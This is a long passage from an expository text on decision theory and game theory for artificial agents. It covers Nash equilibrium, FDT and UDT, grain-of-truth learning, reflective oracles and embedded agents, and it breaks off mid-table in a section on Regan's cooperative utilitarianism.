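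Suppose the agent plays paper with probability *p*, stone with probability *s* and scissors with probability *c*. An opponent who knows these numbers expects

- *s* − *c* from paper,
- *c* − *p* from stone,
- *p* − *s* from scissors.

The three expected scores add up to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one is positive, and an opponent who picks that play wins on average. They are all zero only when *p*, *s* and *c* are equal, so each must be one third. The opponent is then indifferent between its three plays. If the opponent mixes in the same way, the agent is indifferent too, so neither can gain by changing.

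This pair of policies is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one. If a player mixes unevenly, it loses on average when the other player best responds. It could get 0 by mixing evenly, so its uneven mix isn't a best response.

The scientist's problem had a different form. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes an ordinary decision problem as one in which the agent has a utility U(*x*, *y*) for each action *x* and observation *y*, and a probability Q(*y* given *x*) of each observation after each action. The agent chooses the *x* with the highest expected utility.

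When the environment is another agent, the first agent lacks Q but has a second utility function, V, which describes what the other agent wants. Game theorists use a solution concept such as Nash equilibrium to derive a substitute for Q from U and V, and the first agent can then maximise as usual.

Finding the substitute is where the form changes. A maximiser takes the other side's behaviour as given and looks for one policy. A game theorist looks for a pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, such that

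π₁ is a best response to π₂, and π₂ is a best response to π₁.

Mathematicians call such a pair a fixed point, because replacing each policy with a best response to the other can leave the pair unchanged. "Always scissors" can't be part of such a pair, because its best response is stone, and the best response to stone is paper, not scissors.

Randomising also plays a different role in the two problems. Ortega and colleagues note that, when Q is given, there is always a best policy that doesn't randomise, because a mixture's expected utility is only an average of its actions' expected utilities. Paper-scissors-stone has no equilibrium without randomising, but even at the equilibrium, maximising expected utility gives the agent no reason to mix evenly. If the opponent plays each option a third of the time, "always scissors" scores 0 on average, the same as every other policy. The even mixture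 is useful only because the opponent might find out what the agent is doing and respond.

The even mixture gives up possible gains in exchange for that protection. It scores 0 instead of 0.03 against the opponent in the scientist's record, and it also scores 0 against a player who always plays stone, though paper would win every round.

Ortega and colleagues also solve two extreme cases in which the agent moves first and the other agent responds. The average over the other agent's responses becomes a minimum if the other agent wants the exact opposite of what the agent wants, and a maximum if both want the same thing. Suppose a safe action yields 4 or 3 depending on the response, and a risky one yields 10 or 0. The agent should play safe against an enemy, since the safe action then yields 3 and the risky one 0. It should take the risk with a friend, which yields 10, or if a coin toss determines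 the response, since the risky action's expected value is then 5 against 3.5 for the safe one. Most agents are neither pure friends nor pure enemies, and then U and V can be compatible with more than one substitute for Q.

### The case for treating opponents like nature

Perhaps the agent should use its own judgment to fill in Q, as it would for any other unknown probability. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) found that if we take this view, some textbook distinctions seem unimportant, such as that between two players and many, or between games of pure conflict and other games. They also found that the distinction between playing once and playing repeatedly becomes more important than usual.

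Levi's *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998) explains an argument by Kadane and Larkey. A Bayesian agent maximises expected utility by its own probabilities, but Bayesian theory doesn't specify what probabilities it should give to other players' choices. Whether the others are rational, or think the agent is rational, is an empirical question like any other, so the agent should use whatever evidence it has. Kadane and Larkey pointed out that players could all be rational in this sense without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

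On their view, the scientist's only mistake was that his model of the opponent didn't allow for learning. Let *a* be his probability that the opponent has caught on and will now play stone, and suppose that otherwise the opponent plays as before. Scissors is then worth 0.03 − 1.03*a*, and paper is worth −0.01 + 1.01*a*. Paper becomes the better play once *a* is above about 2%, so even a small risk of detection is enough reason for the scientist to give up scissors, and he doesn't need a new decision theory to see this.

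People who program game-playing agents have met the same problem. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) report that fitting a single estimate of the opponent's strategy to a database of past play has worked well against weak agents in poker. But the estimate is almost certain to be somewhat wrong, and an agent that relies on it can do badly. They prefer a probability distribution over all the strategies the opponent might have. In a single round of paper-scissors-stone this would change little, because the expected score depends only on the average of those strategies. A distribution helps more if the agent can observe the opponent and update it. The agent will still mispredict an opponent who adapts, unless the agent's designer included adaptive opponents among the possibilities.

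The improved scientist has a further problem if the opponent also models him. An opponent who expects him to switch to paper will play scissors. To choose a value for *a*, the scientist has to estimate how far ahead the opponent thinks, while the opponent does the same for him, and it isn't obvious that both estimates can be right.

John Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, published in the same issue of the journal. He argued that solution concepts describe what it means to act rationally when all players expect each other to act rationally, and that rejecting them discards the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that solution concepts can help a player form reasonable expectations even about opponents who aren't fully rational.

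How useful it is to know that the other player is rational depends on the game. Suppose Row can take a certain 2 points or gamble on an action that yields 3 if Column goes left and 0 if Column goes right. If Row thinks left and right are equally likely, the gamble has an expected value of 1.5, so Row takes the 2 points. But if Row knows that Column is rational and does better by going left whatever Row does, Row can be sure of getting 3 from the gamble. In this game, Harsanyi is right that ignoring Column's rationality would waste useful information.

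In paper-scissors-stone, the same information doesn't rule out any play, because each is a best response to some belief about the opponent. Nash equilibrium gives a prediction only by adding the assumption that each player's policy is a best response to what the others actually do. Kadane and Larkey can accept Harsanyi's information as evidence, and their agent would also take the gamble for 3 points. They only have to deny that an agent can always infer from rationality alone which equilibrium to expect, or that it should expect one at all.

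Frahm (2019), in *Rational Choice and Strategic Conflict*, similarly has players treat their opponents "like Nature" and maximise expected utility by their own probabilities. After years of lecturing on game theory, he found it increasingly hard to explain why Nash equilibrium should be the only rational solution, or why any given equilibrium should be rational at all. Frahm reports that Robert Aumann, who introduced correlated equilibrium, told him that Aumann's own view had also moved in this direction over the past decades.

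Frahm also questions strategic independence, the standard assumption that one player's choice doesn't depend on any other player's. His conclusions differ even more from textbook game theory when he drops it. The assumption clearly fails in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the first example in *Functional Decision Theory*. In that paper, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT provides "a unified account of normative rationality for both decision theory and game theory". They say that FDT outperforms CDT and EDT when several agents act on predictions of each other's decisions, and that FDT agents resist extortion and form successful voting coalitions.

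Paper-scissors-stone gives this claim some support. Suppose the opponent can read the agent's probabilities and always plays a best response to them. An FDT agent treats her like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, because her play varies with the output of its decision procedure. If the agent plays stone, scissors and paper with probabilities *s*, *c* and *p*, its expected score is minus the largest of *s* − *c*, *c* − *p* and *p* − *s*. This score is never above 0, and it equals 0 only when the agent mixes evenly. The agent therefore mixes evenly by ordinary maximisation, without assuming that the players are in equilibrium. A CDT agent that holds her play fixed has no such reason to mix evenly.

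But this opponent follows one unchanging rule, so she counts as a fixed environment. The examples Yudkowsky and Soares rely on mostly involve a predictor of this kind or two agents that reason the same way. When two strangers use different procedures and each tries to predict the other, FDT still needs an account of how the other's choice varies with each agent's own. If the choices are unrelated, an FDT agent needs a probability for the other's choice, just as a CDT agent does, and FDT provides no way to find it.

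### No best player

Abram Demski's post *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) argues that UDT offers no conceptual tools for coordination among several agents. In the comments, Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) argued that multiplayer games have no best player, because which player does best depends on which other players exist. He added that this "goes all the way down", since a theory of how to choose the best player also depends on the other players.

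Another commenter proposed proving this with what they called a trivial no-free-lunch theorem, a result showing that no method beats its rivals in every case. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and players may aim for different ones, so the best strategy depends on which one the other player is aiming for.

Here is an example. Two programs have to exchange data, and each can use format A or format B. They get nothing unless they use the same one. Row prefers A and Column prefers B:

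| | Column uses A | Column uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row uses A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row uses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both programs using A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both using B, because a program that switches alone drops to 0. Suppose Row uses A with probability *r*. It gets 2*r* on average if Column always uses A, and 1 − *r* if Column always uses B. The best *r* is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so no policy is best against both. The highest average Row can guarantee itself is 2/3, which it gets by using A a third of the time.

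The examples of Always Defect and Grim showed that no strategy is best against every opponent in a repeated game. The same is true in the format game, which has only one round and where both opponents behave sensibly, since each plays its part in an equilibrium. Nobody reads source code or rewards a particular procedure, so we can't dismiss the example as an unfair problem.

The example proves only that no single policy is best against every opponent. Row has trouble because it doesn't know which Column it faces. If it knew, it would use the matching format under any of the four theories. A decision theory produces a policy from an agent's beliefs, so the same theory can produce A from one set of beliefs and B from another. To conclude that there is no best theory, Slepnev needs the rest of his claim, that the method for choosing among players also depends on who the other players are.

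*ldt and everything else can be irrational* gives an example in which such a method seems to defeat itself. (LDT, or logical decision theory, is the family that includes FDT and UDT.) Two players bargain over $10. One possible player, the "$9 rock", always demands $9. Player X accepts the remaining $1 because it is better than nothing, so the rock gets $9 against X. Another copy of X would get at most $5 on average against X, because their positions are symmetrical. The rock therefore looks like the more rational player.

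A commenter objected that rationality should require an agent to do at least as well as any other agent would in its place, not at least as well as its opponent, and that the rock fails this test against another rock, where it gets $0. The reply was that the rock passes this test too when the problem is "bargain with X", since it gets $9 where X would get $5. Both are right about the numbers, because the rock does better than X against X but worse than X against the rock. The commenter did not object to the no-free-lunch conclusion itself.

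A published theorem with a similar name makes a different claim. In *No Free Lunch Theorem and Black-Box Complexity Analysis for Adversarial Optimisation*, Lehre and Lin (2024) consider algorithms that search for solutions to games. They take a class of games that is closed under permutation, which roughly means that shuffling the payoffs of any game in the class gives another game in the class. If every game in the class is equally likely, any two algorithms have the same expected running time. Because this is an average over a very large class of games, most of them with no useful pattern, it doesn't show that two algorithms do equally well on the games that agents actually play. Slepnev's claim doesn't depend on averaging, since the format game is a single game with two plausible opponents.

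Demski accepted that no strategy works well whatever the other player does, but he thought such a strategy was the wrong thing to look for. He would like game theory to be an application of decision theory, with no reasoning that applies only to other agents. He calls this approach "naturalistic" for want of a better word. Game theory would then be an especially difficult test for a decision theory. The usual view is closer to the game theorist Roger Myerson's remark, which Frahm uses as an epigraph, that game theory can be viewed as an extension of decision theory to two or more decision-makers.

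Demski's proposal has a practical advantage for AI. If an agent followed one rule for objects and another for agents, its designer would have to specify which things count as agents. This is easy for a chess opponent or a falling rock, but harder for a market or a simple trading script. A naturalistic agent could avoid the classification and just predict what each thing will do.

Slepnev replied that game theory doesn't require players to reason in any special way, or even to reason at all. His example was the side-blotched lizard, whose males come in three types with different mating strategies. Each type outcompetes one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. When players do reason, he argued, game theory still shows that they can't escape a situation unilaterally by reasoning. He therefore regards it as an upper bound on all possible decision theories rather than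 an application of some future one.

This is true in the sense that no theory will get an agent more than 1 point in the strangers' prisoner's dilemma if its opponent defects regardless. But agents can sometimes get more than their equilibrium payoffs. An agent who plays paper against a player who always plays stone wins every round, although the equilibrium score is 0. Two FDT agents who know they are twins will both cooperate, although mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

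Slepnev could answer that twins don't act unilaterally, since neither can change its choice without the other changing too. This is fair, but it limits his bound to agents whose choices are independent. The payoff table doesn't show whether two agents' choices are independent, so game theorists have to assume they are, and FDT was meant to help in cases where that assumption fails.

### An optimum for each agent's own uncertainty

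Demski's main complaint is that Nash equilibrium assumes players know which equilibrium they are in. If a game has several, it is hard to see how they could know. He also doubts that a player should always settle for a best response. If Column will find out Row's policy and adapt to it, Row should insist on A, because Column will follow and Row will get 2. This is close to UDT's idea of choosing a policy in advance. But if Column insists on B for the same reason, both get nothing, and Demski notes that choosing policies rather than individual actions probably makes it harder to settle on an equilibrium.

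Another objection in the same thread is that Nash equilibrium assumes unlimited computation. Suppose a game pays one player the seventeenth digit of BB(200) and the other the eighteenth. BB is the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer program can calculate, and nobody could hope to find those digits. The standard analysis still treats the payoffs as known. Demski agrees that Nash equilibrium has serious problems, but acknowledges that classical decision theory also assumes agents who know every logical consequence of what they know.

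Demski thinks decision theory handles ordinary uncertainty better. No policy is best for a single agent in every environment, but one is best given the agent's uncertainty about the environment, and he finds this "a fairly satisfying analysis". The Nash picture has no equivalent. He doesn't think game theory has to lack one, so a better account of games might provide it.

Demski is right that an optimum exists relative to the agent's uncertainty. In the format game, let *q* be Row's probability that Column will use A. Using A is worth 2*q* to Row and using B is worth 1 − *q*, so A is better when *q* is above 1/3, B is better when *q* is below 1/3, and the two are equally good when *q* is exactly 1/3.

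Suppose neither program has any information about the other, and each assigns equal probability to the other's two options. Row's expected payoff is 1 from A and 0.5 from B, so it chooses A. Column's payoffs mirror Row's, so it chooses B, also with an expected payoff of 1. Each program has made the best choice given its probabilities, but both get 0, and this would happen every time two such programs met for the first time.

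Row might foresee that Column will reason its way to B, in which case Row should lower *q* to 0 and use B. If Column makes the corresponding correction, it uses A, and their choices again fail to match. One more step of reasoning returns both programs to their original choices.

These corrections can stop at three pairs of beliefs. In the first, both programs are certain of A, and in the second, both are certain of B. In the third, Row believes that Column uses A a third of the time, and Column believes that Row uses A two thirds of the time. Each program is then indifferent between A and B, so each can mix in the way the other expects. If they do, they match in only four cases out of nine, and each gets an average of 2/3 of a point, less than the 1 point that either would get by agreeing to the other's preferred format.

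These three are the Nash equilibria of the game, so the question of which equilibrium to expect becomes the question of which beliefs to hold. Demski's optimum specifies what each agent should do given its belief, but it doesn't guarantee that two agents' beliefs are compatible, even if both maximise perfectly.

Evidence about other players can sometimes solve this, as Kadane and Larkey would suggest. If Row has watched many programs in Column's position and 80% of them used B, then *q* is 0.2, so B is worth 0.8 to Row and A is worth 0.4. Row uses B and will usually match. If Column has learned from similar experience that programs in Row's position tend to use B, both will use B without needing a theory of equilibrium. Such evidence may be enough for programs that meet often in stable conditions.

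But Demski points out that it is odd to learn how to act in a one-shot game from repeated play, because agents that really do play repeatedly can take advantage of the repetition. Suppose Column learns from the record and would give way after ten rounds in which Row insisted on A. Row would get nothing for ten rounds and 2 points a round afterwards if it insisted, and 1 point a round if it used B throughout. Insisting is therefore better for Row if they play more than twenty rounds, so a Row that expects a long relationship has a reason to distort the record Column learns from. Column has the same reason to insist on B, and while both insist, both get nothing.

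## Whether agents that predict each other can have accurate beliefs

In the format game, Row can learn from past rounds only if it starts by giving some probability to what Column actually does. Suppose Row considers just two possibilities: Column always uses A, or Column always uses B. If Column alternates, two rounds refute both, and Row has no hypothesis left. Row can't come to believe that Column alternates, because that hypothesis started with probability zero and Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so it stays at zero.

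An agent can start with a small positive probability on another agent's true policy and still become confident in it. Suppose Row gives Column's true policy a prior probability of 1%. That policy gives each move Column makes a probability of 1, while all Row's other hypotheses give each of those moves a probability of one half. After ten rounds, the odds on the true policy have risen 1,024-fold, and Row is about 91% sure of it. Game theorists say that a prior like Row's, which gives the true policy a positive probability, contains a grain of truth.

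The condition becomes harder to meet when everyone learns in this way. Suppose every agent gives each policy in a class P a positive probability of being the one another agent follows, and then follows its own best response to that uncertainty. If these best responses are also in P, every agent has given positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class with this property.

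### When the predictor outgrows its class

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of policies that contains the best responses to its own members. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma forever and care less about later rounds than earlier ones. Each policy in the class cooperates until a set round or until either agent defects, and then always defects. One policy has no set round, so it never defects first. An agent that is unsure which of these policies it faces should cooperate until it thinks the other is likely enough to defect soon, and then always defect, which is also a policy in the class.

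The property disappears if we add Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose both players have just defected. The original policies will now defect forever, but Tit for Tat will cooperate again once the agent does. With the strangers' payoffs, cooperating loses the agent a point or two at first, but gains it 2 points in every later round if the opponent is Tit for Tat. If the opponent is likely enough to be Tit for Tat, the best response is to cooperate straight after the opponent's defection, which no policy in the enlarged class does.

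If a best response is missing from the class, we can add it, but Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why this process may never end. Adding agent 1's missing best response and giving it some probability changes agent 2's beliefs. Agent 2's best response may then change to another missing policy, adding that policy changes agent 1's beliefs, and so on. Adding every possible policy at once doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give all of them positive probability.

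According to Leike and colleagues, this problem is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about. For example, AIXI, the theoretical agent from the discussion of universal priors, considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. But as Meulemans and colleagues note, no program can approximate AIXI in this way. AIXI's hypotheses therefore don't include a world that contains a second AIXI, and nothing guarantees that it will learn to predict such a world.

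### What a grain of truth would secure

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 why the condition is worth meeting. Their theorem, restated in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), is about players who repeat the same game forever and see each other's moves. Each player knows its own payoffs and maximises its expected discounted payoff given its beliefs about the others' policies. If every player's beliefs give positive probability to whatever can really happen, then for any margin ε, play eventually comes within ε of the play of an ε-Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies where no player could gain more than ε by switching.

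Players don't have to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational. The proof relies on an older result that a Bayesian's forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the prior contains a grain of truth. Players who best respond to nearly correct forecasts are nearly best responding to each other. They may still be wrong about how others would react to moves that nobody makes, since they never see those reactions.

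Giving the truth a tiny prior probability doesn't delay learning much. Meulemans and colleagues cite a bound on the total prediction error that is proportional to log(1/*w*), where *w* is that prior probability. Lowering *w* from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound.

Demski asked how players could know which equilibrium they are in. For repeated games, the theorem suggests that they could start with ordinary beliefs and learn. Like Kadane and Larkey, Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian to begin with an equilibrium policy, even though its learning eventually leads to equilibrium.

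But two later results suggested that the theorem might rarely apply. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, for a range of games, no class of policies meets all of these conditions at once:

- Every agent learns to predict the others.
- Simple changes to a policy in the class, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another policy in the class.
- For every randomising policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomising policy makes reasonably likely.
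- Every agent can always find a nearly best response in the class.

Matching pennies shows the conflict. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the other player wins if they differ. The last two conditions imply that the class contains a deterministic policy D that is nearly a best response for the matcher. The second condition implies that it also contains Anti-D, which computes D's next move and shows the other side. If the matcher can learn to predict Anti-D, it can win almost every round. But D loses every round to Anti-D, so D can't be nearly a best response.

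Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 by adding a small random amount to each payoff. A player that maximises expected payoff will randomise in matching pennies only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If the random amounts come from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so rational players don't randomise. Then either they fail to predict each other, or one of them doesn't exploit an opponent it can predict.

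### An oracle for programs that use the oracle

Nachbar's argument and Foster and Young's both depend on when agents randomise. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) showed how to build randomness into prediction itself.

If two programs know each other's source code and each runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will stop, doesn't solve this. Programs that use the oracle are no longer ordinary programs, so the oracle can't in general predict them.

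A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle. Each question names a program M and a probability *p*, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is above *p*, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer either way, or at random with any odds.

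A program called Liar queries an oracle about whether Liar will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, Liar would always output 0, and if it always answered no, Liar would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. Answering yes 70% of the time also fails, because Liar would then output 1 with probability 30%, and the oracle must always answer no when the probability is below one half. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time, because Liar then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, where the oracle is allowed to randomise.

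Some programs never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer as though the chance of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5, which divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. A program can find this number to any precision by querying the oracle about one half, then about one quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and so on.

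Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently. They consider a complete list of guesses, which gives an output probability for each program and, for each question, a probability that the oracle answers yes. They then revise the list in one step. A program's new output probability is the average over what it might do next, and each new answer has to follow the oracle's rules. If a permitted revision leaves the list unchanged, the list describes a reflective oracle.

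A fixed-point theorem due to Shizuo Kakutani, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem requires the permitted revisions to form a set without gaps, and the rule for exact ties ensures that they do. Without that rule, an answer would have to jump from a definite no to a definite yes as a probability passed *p*, and neither answer would be correct for Liar. Mixed strategies serve the same purpose in the proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

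An agent can now choose between two actions with a single question. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and let U(1) and U(0) be the agent's utility if it takes action 1 or action 0. The agent describes a program that simulates the world under each action and outputs 1 with probability

(U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. If action 1 has an expected utility of 0.7 and action 0 of 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes action 1. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may randomise, which costs the agent nothing. The simulated world can contain other agents who do the same, and nobody gets stuck in a loop, since an agent only asks about the program and never runs it.

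Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who follow CDT in this way play a Nash equilibrium in any one-round game. In matching pennies, each agent shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. The agents have no special rule for dealing with other players, who are parts of the world program like rocks and clouds. This is close to the "naturalistic" game theory that Demski wanted.

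They also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. In the format game, one oracle leads both programs to use A, another leads both to use B, and a third makes them randomise, which is worse for both. The programs coordinate on A or B because they use the same oracle. Which equilibrium they play therefore depends on which oracle they share, and the theorem doesn't determine that.

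### Learning who the other agents are

In the one-round theorem, each agent has a model of the world that already contains the other agents' programs. Leike and colleagues dropped this assumption and used the oracle to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class consists of every environment that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can generate. There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give each environment a positive weight. A program with the oracle can also generate the weighted average of these environments and compute a best response to it. A Bayesian agent that learns about this class can therefore interact with other agents like itself, and its environment will still be in the class. The class also includes every policy that an ordinary program can compute.

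No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate one. The program assigns tentative answers to the first *k* questions and runs the programs they refer to for *k* steps to look for contradictions. If it finds one, it backtracks; otherwise it moves on to the next question. The answers eventually settle, but there is no general way to tell how close the current answers are to the final ones.

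Whether agents then reach equilibrium depends on what they know about the game. Bayesian agents that don't know the game can fail to reach equilibrium even with a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the matcher in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other player always shows heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three. Either player could win every round by changing its own play, the matcher by always showing heads or its opponent by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither does, because each has a dogmatic prior of the kind Leike and Hutter constructed, which makes it almost sure that any departure from its routine would mean zero reward forever.

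Leike and colleagues prove convergence for agents that explore more by using Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. If every agent does this over the class, then for any ε > 0 the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 over time. This holds in any computable multi-agent environment, whether the agents compete or cooperate. The agents don't need to know at the start that other agents exist.

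In the theorem, a best response is the best an agent can do from its current situation, so the traps that Leike and Hutter described are still a problem. Two agents whose exploration had led them into a trap together would count as having reached equilibrium.

The 2016 paper claimed that convergence for Bayesian agents in known repeated games followed directly from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, say that it didn't fully state or prove this result. They prove it by constructing a policy that mixes all the policies in the class and still belongs to the class. Each player predicts its opponents as if each of them followed this mixture, and plays a best response. Kalai and Lehrer's conditions then hold, so play comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. Players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, contrary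 to the 2016 paper. The new version also allows more than two actions, and programs can still approximate it in the limit.

In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time, although they are not designed to randomise.

Wyeth and colleagues also explain why the earlier impossibility results don't apply. Their class violates Nachbar's condition about deterministic policies. It contains a policy that in round *t* queries the oracle about the *t*-th program on a list of all programs, and takes whichever action that program is less likely to take. Every deterministic program is on the list, and in the round matching its position it takes an action that this policy never takes.

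They reply to Foster and Young that a countable class cannot include payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle determines how to complete programs that never finish, which gives it enough influence over the players' exact beliefs to make heads and tails equal in value.

That reply depends on the shared oracle, because nothing else would adjust two strangers' beliefs until both were perfectly indifferent. Wyeth and colleagues themselves find it hard to see what could justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. They speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

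### Agents that predict themselves

The agents in *Reflective Oracles* follow CDT, so two copies that meet in a single prisoner's dilemma both defect, and each correctly expects the other to. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object to defecting in this case. In their version, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. They argue that an agent should cooperate even if the opponent makes the same choice only 90% of the time, since cooperating then yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

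Meulemans and colleagues built their theory around this kind of link between agents. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate from that environment. Their "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes. Each universe is a hypothesis about everything the agent will observe and do, so the agent learns about itself from its actions as well as its observations.

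To choose, the agent needs to know what would follow from each action. Let ρ be its forecast, averaged over all the universes it considers possible, and let *h* be the history so far. An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected discounted reward when the agent predicts its next observation *e* after action *a* by

ρ(*e* given *h* and *a*).

Here the agent treats *a* as evidence about which universe it lives in, which is EDT applied to one action at a time. The forecast has to give every action positive probability, since conditioning on an action with probability zero is undefined. Under the causal alternative, the agent would update its beliefs about universes on its observations but not on its actions.

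Meulemans and colleagues choose EDT because it allows forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, and because it matches current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions. They decide against FDT because it is hard to formalise for sequences of decisions and isn't closely related to such models.

The first reason favours EDT only if we want a decision theory to produce cooperation, and the second concerns what is easy to build. EDT also does badly in other problems, such as XOR blackmail, where it recommends paying even though agents who pay lose more on average than agents who refuse. An embedded agent whose beliefs matched that scenario would pay for the same reason.

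Whether an embedded agent cooperates depends on how strong it thinks the evidential link is between its choice and the other agent's. Suppose that in the strangers' prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and otherwise the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent thinks that with probability *s* the other agent makes the same choice it does, and that otherwise the other agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever the agent does. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 1.5 + 1.5*s*, and defecting has one of 3 − 2*s*. An embedded agent therefore cooperates when *s* is above 3/7, or about 43%, whereas a CDT agent defects at any *s*.

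Agents can resemble each other because they come from the same source, as copies of one AI model do, or because they have found similar solutions to similar problems. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent should expect some resemblance even before it has any evidence. A prior that favours universes with short descriptions also favours universes where agents are alike, because one description can cover several agents. They prove that with such a prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. But the amount can be very small, and in the example above a slight resemblance wouldn't be enough for cooperation.

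Meulemans and colleagues also define two new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to the others'. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are best responses given how similar the agents really are. Cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. They need additional conditions to prove convergence towards embedded equilibria.

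That gap matters even when the agents are identical. Suppose two copies of an agent meet repeatedly, and each starts out believing that if it cooperated, the other would probably defect. Both defect, and their predictions are right every time. Neither learns that if it had cooperated, the other would have too, so their false belief can survive any amount of experience. They can stay in a subjective embedded equilibrium in which both do worse than they could.

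Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to embedded agents in order to meet the grain of truth condition. They also prove that an alternative exists, a predictor they call the reflective universal inductor. Its hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

### Accurate beliefs in a bad equilibrium

In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike warns that convergence to equilibrium doesn't imply cooperation. Two agents that use Thompson sampling in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may end up defecting forever, since constant mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium. Which outcome they reach depends on their priors and on chance.

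A small difference between priors can decide the outcome. Suppose two Bayesian agents play the strangers' prisoner's dilemma forever, and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. Each agent thinks the other follows either Grim or Always Defect. Against Grim, cooperating throughout is worth 30 points in total, while defecting from the start is worth 5 in the first round and a total of 9 afterwards. Against Always Defect, defecting from the start is worth 10, and opening with cooperation is worth 9. Cooperation is therefore the better opening if the probability of Grim is above 1 in 17, or about 6%.

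If both agents start at 7%, both cooperate. Each concludes from the first round that it faces Grim, and they get 3 points a round from then on. If both start at 5%, both defect. Each concludes that it faces Always Defect, and they get 1 point a round. In both cases the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, and from the second round on they predict each other perfectly.

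## Judging a theory by what happens when everyone follows it

Both pairs of agents in the Grim example followed the same decision theory, yet one pair ended up defecting forever. Neither agent in that pair chose badly given its beliefs, so we can call the result a failure only by a standard that applies to the two agents together.

General adoption offers one: we judge a theory by the joint play that results when every agent follows it. We could also ask how well a single follower does among agents who follow something else, or how well followers do in a mixed population. The answers can differ. Take the strangers' prisoner's dilemma and two simple rules, "cooperate" and "defect". If a fraction *x* of the population cooperates and agents meet at random, a cooperator gets 3*x* on average and a defector gets 1 + 4*x*:

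| | Everyone follows the rule | One agent follows it, the rest follow the other rule | Half follow it, half follow the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Cooperating comes out ahead only if everyone does it. In a mixed population, defectors score 1 + *x* points more than cooperators, however many cooperators there are.

These rules don't depend on who the opponent is. An agent that follows a decision theory can take the other agents into account, so one theory might do well whether one agent follows it, some do, or all do. Thirty years before LessWrong took up the question, a philosopher worked out what such a theory would require.

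### Two agents, two buttons

Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) is about moral theories. Utilitarians agree that people should bring about the best consequences, but some judge each person's act and others judge patterns of behaviour that everyone could follow. Utilitarian agents all share one goal, so any trouble they have comes only from coordination, not from conflicting interests.

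Regan's main example has two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. Neither can influence what the other does. The numbers are the total value of the outcome, which both want to be as high as possible:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
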